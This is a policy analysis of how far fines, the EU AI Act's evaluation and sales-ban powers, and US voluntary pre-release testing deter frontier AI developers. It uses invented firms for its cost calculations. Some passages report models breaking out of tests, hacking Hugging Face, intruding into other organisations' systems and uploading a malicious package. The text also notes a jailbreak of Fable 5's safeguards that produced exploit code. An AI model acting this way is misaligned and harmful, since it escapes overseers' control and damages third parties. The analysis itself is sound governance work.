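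Criminologists have much more evidence on whether the chance of being caught or the severity of punishment deters crime more. Nagin reviewed this research, which mostly concerns police and prisons, in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He found that raising the chance of being caught deters crime more effectively than making punishment harsher. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost. Well-targeted policing, for example at places where many crimes happen, did reduce crime.

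The severity of a penalty may matter more to a developer than to a burglar. Many criminals act on impulse or don't know the sentence for their crime, whereas a developer's lawyers know the maximum fine and have weeks to discuss it. Nagin's result is also specifically about the chance of being caught, which is already close to 100 per cent when a company publicly launches a model without submitting it. The authority may still fail to act or lose in court, and studies of police patrols provide little evidence about that.

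The evidence on companies is less clear. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis that statistically averages the results of 58 studies of corporate crime. New laws, punishments and regulatory measures such as inspections mostly had small or inconsistent effects on their own. Combinations of these measures had the clearest deterrent effect, on both companies and the people who work in them. Regular inspections with an element of cooperation or education also showed some promise.

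For AI, this favours a fine backed by inspections and clear guidance over a fine alone. The size of the benefit is hard to estimate because the studies cover offences as different as pollution and fraud, many had weak designs, and authorities that use several measures at once may be better funded or more determined. The average company studied was also far less wealthy than a frontier developer and less able to fight every case to the highest court.

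### Data-protection fines

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer match in some respects, because it allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover and applies to many of the same technology companies. It took effect on 25 May 2018, when nobody knew how strictly the authorities would enforce it.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside technology companies they used for tasks such as showing advertisements or measuring traffic. These companies often collect visitors' personal data. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, websites' use of them for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. By the end of 2018 overall use had recovered, but use of advertising companies, which regulators were scrutinising most closely, remained lower.

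Websites seem to have prepared for heavy fines at first, then relaxed when few came. The study can't prove this, because businesses also had time to find lawful ways of working with the same partners. But the lasting change in advertising suggests that regulators' attention mattered, not only the maximum fine in the statute. Compliance with a new AI regulator's rules might likewise be highest in the first months, then fall if the first company to ignore them faces no consequences.

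The effect of fining an individual company is harder to study, because the authority usually also orders the company to change its conduct. In January 2023, for example, the Irish authority fined Meta €390 million over personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram and gave it three months to comply. Meta changed its legal justification but still did not ask users for consent. In August Norway began fining it a million kroner (about $100,000) a day. Meta said it intended to ask for consent but kept the advertising running. In November, soon after European regulators decided to extend Norway's temporary ban on the advertising to the whole European Economic Area, Meta introduced a choice between consenting and paying for a subscription.

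The sequence suggests that a ban covering the whole market influenced Meta more than the fines did. But the Court of Justice had also ruled against Meta's legal position in July, so Meta's response can't be attributed to the ban alone. Norway's daily fine did not produce immediate compliance. It was tiny for a company of Meta's size, like the €1 million a day that failed to deter Birch.

A fine may also penalise a company by lowering its share price. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, found that share prices fell by about 1 per cent on average within three days of a fine's announcement. A 1 per cent fall would take $10 billion off the value of a $1 trillion company, far more than any GDPR fine, though it is doubtful that companies this large lose the same percentage. A lower share price also doesn't show that a company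 handled data any better afterwards.

### Whether AI developers would be easier or harder to deter

The best reason to expect deterrence to work better for AI is that public launches are visible. The FTC and DOJ have to look for missing filings among thousands of deals, and they discovered the Edwards deal partly by luck, whereas an AI authority would have only a handful of companies to watch. Other developers would also be watching how the authority responded to a violation. If Shimshack and Ward's result applied even partly to AI, one prompt and well-founded penalty would influence the whole market.

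The best reason to expect it to work worse is that a model can earn most of its money before the legal process has any effect. Illumina's purchase was a lasting change, so the companies could still be kept separate 72 days later, and the purchase could still be undone after three years. If Birch submitted its model on launch day, an order 72 days later would come six weeks after the 30-day assessment had finished.

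Suppose the remaining penalty, the fine, arrives 23 months after the launch, as Illumina's did after the purchase. With the same 10 per cent return and 90 per cent chance of paying as before, the maximum fine gives an expected penalty of about €675 million, still more than the €600 million Birch would gain. But if there is also a one-in-four chance that a court rules that the authority had no power to act, the expected penalty falls to about €506 million and Birch skips the assessment.

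The visibility of a launch therefore helps only an authority that can act quickly. For public launches by well-known developers, a clear legal duty and an order issued within days would probably secure better compliance than the record of merger fines suggests. If enforcement were as slow as it usually is in European merger control, the largest developers could reasonably expect to have replaced a model before they had to pay a fine for releasing it.

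## European Union fines and sales bans for AI models

Since 10 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a general-purpose model off the market before opening a formal case, so it can legally act within days of a launch. EU law doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, but the developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, and officials may examine the results or run their own tests.

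### From training run to launch

Suppose Birch, an invented developer with a turnover of €30 billion, plans a model well above the compute threshold for systemic risk. Article 52 of the AI Act sets a two-week deadline for notifying the Commission, which usually falls before the main training run ends. Birch can keep training without waiting for a reply, because the notification is not an application for approval.

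Article 55 also requires Birch to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing by a red team. Birch must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

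The article sets no pass mark and no deadline for Birch to finish testing. Only the Act's preamble adds that developers should evaluate a model especially before it first goes on the market.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory must write a framework for handling systemic risks within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and send the AI Office a copy within five working days of completing it. Before launch, the signatory must also write a model report that describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, unless it is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe enough, or the company looked for qualified evaluators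 and found none.

A company should send the AI Office its model report by the day the model goes on the market. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can send the full report up to 15 working days after that, as long as it sends an interim version first. Officials may therefore get the full test results three weeks after the model's release.

Because EU law imposes no waiting period, Birch loses almost nothing by filing the paperwork and has little reason to skip it. But a thorough test or a repair could delay the launch and cost €20 million a day, so Birch is tempted to test too lightly.

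*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. Meta has the same duties under Article 55, but it must demonstrate compliance in another way and can expect more questions from officials. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

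### Four grounds for a fine

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from these developers. If those aren't enough to judge whether a developer complies, or if the Commission's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts raises an alert, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to follow the rules or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

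The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands access or orders a measure. If the developer offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. This could get a dangerous model fixed much sooner than a contested case would, though Christoph warns that if the office accepted vague assurances, developers would learn that it wants to avoid confrontation.

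The European Commission's *Article 101* contains the fines. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently

1. breaks the relevant rules of the Act,
2. ignores a request for documents or information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers,
3. disobeys a measure under Article 93, or
4. fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine for each of the four is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 does not contain the lower maximum of 1 per cent that Christoph gives for withholding information or access. With that lower limit, Birch might save money by refusing officials access to a badly assessed model, because it would risk a fine of €300 million rather than €900 million. Under the actual rule, Birch risks €900 million either way, and the Commission can fine it for refusing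 without proving anything about the model. A company might still refuse access if it expected an evaluation to end in a recall.

The maximum fine is €15 million for developers with a turnover below €500 million, which may be too low to deter some of them. Skipping a month of outside testing was worth €32 million to Alder, the smaller invented developer. If a proper evaluation under Article 55 also took a month, a €15 million fine wouldn't deter Alder even if it were certain. Three per cent of Alder's turnover would exceed €32 million only if that turnover were above about €1.07 billion. For a small company with a valuable model, losing its European sales is a greater threat than the fine.

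When the Commission sets a fine, it has to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and what promises the developer made under the Code. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a developer that appeals risks a larger one.

### What officials can see

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations and fines work. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

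When the Commission demands access to a model, it must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. Within that limit, officials can ask for the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. They can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running, and to get every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can set a minimum speed, which stops a developer from granting access through a connection too slow to use.

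Unlike a notified body checking a high-risk system, the Commission doesn't have to try every other method before it asks for the weights.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the officials do. If Birch could read the officials' test questions, it could work out what worried them and train the model to do well on those questions. But companies also use logs to detect thieves, which is especially important during an evaluation with access to the weights. The regulation allows the Commission to demand this only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

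The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate models, either from a list of applicants or directly from the Scientific Panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared owners, managers and staff, as well as any contracts with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but the developer can object to the appointment. The people with the most practice at testing frontier models usually got it by working for the companies that make them, so the Commission could have to choose between an experienced tester and a clearly independent one.

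A fine takes longer because the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for an answer of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, but only its outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential parts of other companies' papers. The Commission has no deadline for its final decision except the limitation period.

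The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine, or five years from the end of a continuing violation. Each information request, demand for access or invitation to a dialogue restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission could therefore fine a developer in December 2036 for a launch in December 2026. With the same 10 per cent return as before, €900 million paid then is worth about €347 million today, far less than the €600 million the developer gained by launching a month early. The long period helps officials who discover a hidden violation late, but it does little to deter a developer that expects them to use all of it.

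### How close the Commission comes to a veto

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission respond much faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must first find prima facie that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a violation before a full investigation. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

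On paper, this power covers a model that is not yet on sale. Suppose Birch plans to launch a model on Monday, and on Friday an employee uses the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report that Birch skipped its tests for biological risks. The Commission could forbid the launch before Monday. Article 5(3) doesn't require the Commission to evaluate the model first, and it sets no maximum length for the order.

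Without the employee, the Commission would probably know too little to act. It learned from Birch's notification that the model existed, but it may not receive the test results until launch day or later. If officials know nothing about a model, its developer has to wait under an approval regime but can launch under Article 5(3).

The Commission would also have to identify a violation that had already happened. This would be easy if Birch had never notified it of the model or had ignored an information request. It would be harder if Birch's tests were merely poor, because the Act does not cover testing and development before a model enters the market, and Birch could argue that it still had until Monday to finish. The Commission could respond that, under its guidelines, the duty to assess risks begins at the start of the main training run. It could also treat an obviously dangerous model as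 evidence that Birch had failed to reduce the risks, but only if the Commission had seen the danger.

A developer might challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The Commission based the regulation on provisions about carrying out evaluations and fining developers, and Article 101 doesn't mention interim measures. After Illumina escaped its merger fine because the Commission lacked jurisdiction, any well-advised company would raise this point. The Commission has a decent reply. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice let it order urgent, temporary measures in competition cases although the law at the time didn't mention them. Article 93 of the AI Act also lets the Commission restrict sales. No court has yet ruled on Article 5(3).

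The penalties also have a gap, because disobeying an interim order isn't one of the four grounds for a fine. The Commission could close it by issuing the same order under Article 93 or by fining the developer for the original violation. Few companies that sell to European banks and hospitals would openly defy a sales ban anyway.

How quickly the Commission would use the power is uncertain. It has long had a similar power in competition law, but in 2019 it took 16 weeks after opening a case against the chip maker Broadcom to order interim measures. That was its first such order in 18 years. If it were as slow with AI models, Birch would have nearly four months of sales before the order. Article 5(3) comes close to a power to block release when officials already know about a model and can connect it with a clear violation, but the Commission would act on most other models after their launch.

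### Five months to get Mythos

The longest dispute over access so far began before the Commission had any of these powers. Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April 2026, but shared the model only with selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. European officials wanted the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to have access too.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups urged the Commission to get ENISA access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a public hearing because of the short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that by 1 June Anthropic was ready to let ENISA join Glasswing.

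Later that month, the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic an export control directive, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Some early testers, including Cisco, kept their access to a preview version, but ENISA was cut off, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.

On 10 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, and credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The confirmation came five months after Anthropic's announcement. ENISA had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. Techzine reported that ENISA still didn't have the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment.

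The Commission hasn't said whether the threat of a fine helped ENISA get the model. ENISA got it less than six weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, but Anthropic had agreed in principle two months before they did, and the American order accounts for at least some of the delay. The arrangement was also voluntary, and ENISA is a separate agency from the AI Office, so the case doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to a formal demand under Article 92. Neither side has said which safeguards were switched on in ENISA's version, and that could greatly affect what its tests find.

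### Formal requests and possible proceedings

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. His firm represents AI companies in the EU, and he had found the office very cooperative before the requests.

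Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

OpenAI and Anthropic were already in talks with the Commission by then. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during testing. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the office was asking about security,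 external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

The Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened proceedings against either company, and none of the requests had led to a fine or sales ban.

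If the cases go ahead, they will test how far the AI Act applies to work done before a model's release. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the hacks, because both happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission might instead treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

The Commission's argument looks stronger for a model that later went on sale. Mythos 5, for example, was one of four Anthropic models that reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations, and it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Even if the law exempts the test, a developer that supplies such a model to EU customers can hardly leave the incident out of its risk assessment.

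Developers would learn less from these cases about the penalty for skipping an assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic are under scrutiny for what their models did during tests, and nobody has accused either of launching an untested model. Any estimate of how likely the Commission is to punish a missing or careless evaluation is still mostly guesswork.

### Staff, tariffs and the credibility of the threat

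The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these aren't sufficient, according to its page of official answers, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Dialogue is probably the quickest way to improve the work of a developer that wants to comply, but a developer that doesn't may expect it to delay any serious action by several months.

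Most developers of systemic-risk models have signed the Code, so they publicly accept evaluation before release. Google signed in 2025 but warned that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

The Commission has few staff to check these companies. The unit that enforces the rules had 36 staff when the powers took effect, The Next Web reported, or about one for each company that received a request in August. Agence Europe counted 40 people working on AI safety among the AI Office's 140 staff. The office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026), but it has trouble hiring. Its staff must be EU citizens, and applications take so long that some candidates accept other jobs, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Christoph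 cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

This shortage matters most when a developer submits a long, tidy report about weak tests. Someone then has to read it, notice what is missing and perhaps repeat the tests, while other developers submit their own reports.

American pressure could also lower the chance of a fine. President Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google in July 2026, according to The Next Web. The Commission both enforces the AI Act and runs the EU's trade policy, so the officials deciding whether to fine an American developer have colleagues who would have to deal with the tariffs. If this pressure lowered the chance of Birch paying the maximum fine from 90 to 60 per cent, the expected penalty would fall from €810 million to €540 million, and launching a month early would again be worth the risk. Mistral, a French company,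 can't expect Washington's protection, so the threat of a fine may be most credible against developers that are not building the strongest models.

The Google fine is also evidence that the Commission will punish large American companies despite the pressure, as is the €120 million fine it gave the social network X in December 2025 under the EU's law on online platforms. But the Commission had opened the X case two years earlier. Christoph points out that none of the first cases under that law led to a fine within a year, though he believes they still made platforms take their duties more seriously.

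The Commission can still decide for itself under a tariff threat, but an American export order may prevent the developer from complying. If the US government barred Anthropic from sharing a model with foreign officials, and the Commission demanded access to it under Article 92, Anthropic would have to break one law or the other. Article 101 allows a fine only for an intentional or negligent failure, and Anthropic could argue that obeying its own government was neither. The Commission could still try to keep the model off the European market, but European companies would then lose a tool for finding flaws in their software, while attackers elsewhere might still have it.

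## Voluntary government testing and the pressure behind it

The leading American developers let government testers examine many of their models before release, although no US federal or British statute penalizes them for refusing. They cooperate partly because the testers are useful and partly because a dissatisfied government can hurt a company in other ways.

### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the testing body in the US Commerce Department, works through agreements with individual companies. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports more than 40 evaluations,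 including some of unreleased models. That total may include tests done after release, and nobody publishes a list of the models that developers withheld from testing, so the share of new models that CAISI evaluates before release is unknown.

The agreements give CAISI access that would be hard to compel. Developers frequently supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what the model can do instead of how often it refuses. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where officials can use questions they could not show to a company.

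Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also depends on developers' consent. It was one of the testers that attacked the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before the model launched in June 2026.

A developer can have selfish reasons to agree to voluntary testing. Alder, the smaller invented developer, skipped outside testing mainly because a month's wait would have cost it sales. If government staff test the model for free while Alder is still finishing its product, Alder loses almost no sales and should accept. Goodwill is much less reliable when a test would delay the launch, which is also when the testers are most likely to have found a problem.

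### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. This also meant that a private company was choosing who could use a model with unusual hacking abilities.

By early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not to block them. A draft from that month allowed up to 90 days for the review. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pushed for 14 days, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied the president before he dropped the draft. Tech Jack Solutions, which collected these reports, notes that the White House has not confirmed them.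 If the review delayed a launch by its full length, shortening it from 90 days to 14 would be worth about €1.5 billion to Birch, the larger invented developer, which earns €20 million a day.

President Trump signed a milder order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up the following arrangement:

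1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests, to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. They set a threshold on it, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count as one.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
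5. The government and the developer work together to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be a covered model. CAISI might still test it under its own agreement.

Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot use Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including any that would support one. Section 5 also denies companies any right they could enforce in court, so a developer that thought officials were ignoring 3(c) could not sue under the order.

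### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days later the government used one of those other powers. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for a few trusted partners. On 12 June Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

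In a client note titled *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. A senior official instead blamed the directive on Anthropic's response to the government's concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

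Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days off the market. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, customers went without a useful product and got a slightly worse one back, with little gain in safety. But Anthropic has a stake in that account. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no specific details of the government's concern, so outsiders cannot compare the two sides' evidence.

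Before the controls on Fable 5 had ended, two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. According to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview.

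OpenAI's own policy did not call for the restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, was below the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. OpenAI complied anyway but told the government it did not want this to become the normal procedure. About two weeks after the preview began, the administration gave the "green light" for a public launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

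The government was also taking over the choice of early users. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partner lists of their cyber security programmes, through a new scheme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

Officials have described their role inconsistently. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Approval is hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary system. For those weeks in June and July, the two companies' newest models in practice needed government approval, though no statute had created such a requirement.

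### The August framework and the September accord

Officials finished the voluntary framework on 1 August and discussed it three days later at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed to it, but the public doesn't know which models it covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

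In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the AI review framework to be published. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers had mostly not taken part in the discussions.

Officials have good reason to hide the test questions from developers and attackers. That reason does not justify hiding the deadlines, who makes the decision, or how a developer can dispute a result.

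Later that month the White House cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models, and added "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration dropped the request in October, but by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British testers. Britain could not insist because no law entitled it to the model, and the episode shows that voluntary testing can easily fail when a developer has to satisfy two governments.

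On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), give oversight staff enough authority, use independent assessors, and have a board committee review progress. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

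The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by 31 December. They are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract in December, then launch several models before the auditor reported on anything.

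The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that negotiated these dates, has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but it attached no legal penalty of its own.

### Where the pressure comes from

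A task force without legal powers can still worry a company if other parts of the government have those powers. The main pressures differ in their legal basis and in whether declining a test is enough to trigger them.

| Pressure | Legal basis | What the developer could lose | Is declining a test enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal contracts | Procurement law, including powers to exclude risky suppliers | Sales to agencies and perhaps to their contractors | Only if an agency makes testing a condition |
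| Export controls | Export-control law | Foreign users, and in practice perhaps all users | No, but it may add to officials' distrust |
| Consumer protection | The ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Legal costs, freedom to design its products, and fines for later violations | Only if the company had promised the test |
| New legislation | None until Congress acts | Its choice about testing | No, but refusals strengthen the case for a law |
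| Reputation | None | Customers, staff and officials' goodwill | Yes, if people find out and care |

Of these, export controls have had the clearest effect. Violating them can lead to heavy fines or prison, so Anthropic obeyed within hours. But the law doesn't require anyone to submit a model for testing, and because it punishes forbidden exports, it would be awkward to use against a developer that had only declined a test.

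The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the export controls began (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, links the government's treatment of the company to a dispute over the terms for using its AI on classified systems. Although that dispute was about a contract rather than testing, other developers could see what might happen if they fell out with the government. But the government can't easily threaten to stop buying a product it needs, and by May the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies get around the label because they wanted Anthropic's new models.

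The threat of legislation was weak in September, when Trump opposed new federal rules and House Speaker Mike Johnson described agreement as elusive. It grew stronger in December, when more serious bills appeared. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law, as Hashim and colleagues observe. Not every developer would see that as a punishment. Anthropic said in a June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

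Reputational pressure to take part in testing may gain some legal force over time. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become standards of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a reasonable company. If nearly every developer let the government test its models, a victim's lawyer could ask why the defendant had not. Such a lawsuit is plausible, since OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' hack of Hugging Face.

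### The Federal Trade Commission and broken promises

Consumer-protection law can give a voluntary promise legal consequences. Suppose Birch tells customers that independent experts test every model before release, then launches one that nobody outside the company has seen. No testing law would apply, but the FTC could argue that Birch had deceived its customers. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead a reasonable customer and mattered to the customer's decision.

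The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban. Instead, it seeks an order governing the company's future conduct, and can then ask for up to $53,088 for each violation of the order, the same figure that applies to each day of a late merger filing. Facebook, for example, paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 order about its privacy promises. But Birch could expect no fine for its first untested launch.

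In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reports that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

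A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence but doesn't accuse it of anything. The inquiry could still make developers check that their safety claims are true. It gives them less reason to do more testing, because they can also avoid deception by making weaker promises, such as "We may consult outside experts where appropriate", which is almost impossible to break. The September accord helps a little because six companies have publicly made the same promises, and any that withdrew would attract attention.

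### Whether the pressure amounts to deterrence

No legislature has set a penalty for declining these tests, so a developer that skips them risks no fine. But it can still weigh what it gains by skipping them against the other things officials might do.

Suppose officials ask Birch to delay a public launch by two weeks, about as long as GPT-5.6 spent in its restricted preview. Agreeing costs Birch €280 million. If it refuses, it may face a suspension like Fable 5's, and 19 days without sales would cost €380 million. Birch has a financial reason to agree if

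(r − c) × L > D,

where r is the chance of a suspension if it refuses, c is the chance of one even if it agrees, L is the loss from the suspension and D is the cost of the delay. With these figures, refusing would have to raise the chance of a suspension by about 74 percentage points. That is a lot to believe about a government that calls its system voluntary.

But Birch can't know that the suspension would last only 19 days, because export-control law sets no such limit. If it expected a 60-day suspension, the loss would be €1.2 billion, and a difference of about 23 percentage points would be enough. An open-ended threat can therefore persuade a company even when officials seem fairly unlikely to carry it out.

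The Fable 5 case also affects c. Anthropic let American and British officials test the model before launch but still lost it three days afterwards. The administration would reply that early cooperation doesn't excuse a poor response to a later warning. But if other developers conclude that submitting a model offers little protection, they have less reason to submit one.

The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment before agreeing to limit GPT-5.6. The timing is consistent with this, since the request came within two weeks of the directive. OpenAI publicly gave a different reason, saying that a short preview was the strongest path to wider availability, according to The National (2026). Both explanations can be true, and one decision by one company isn't enough evidence to distinguish between them.

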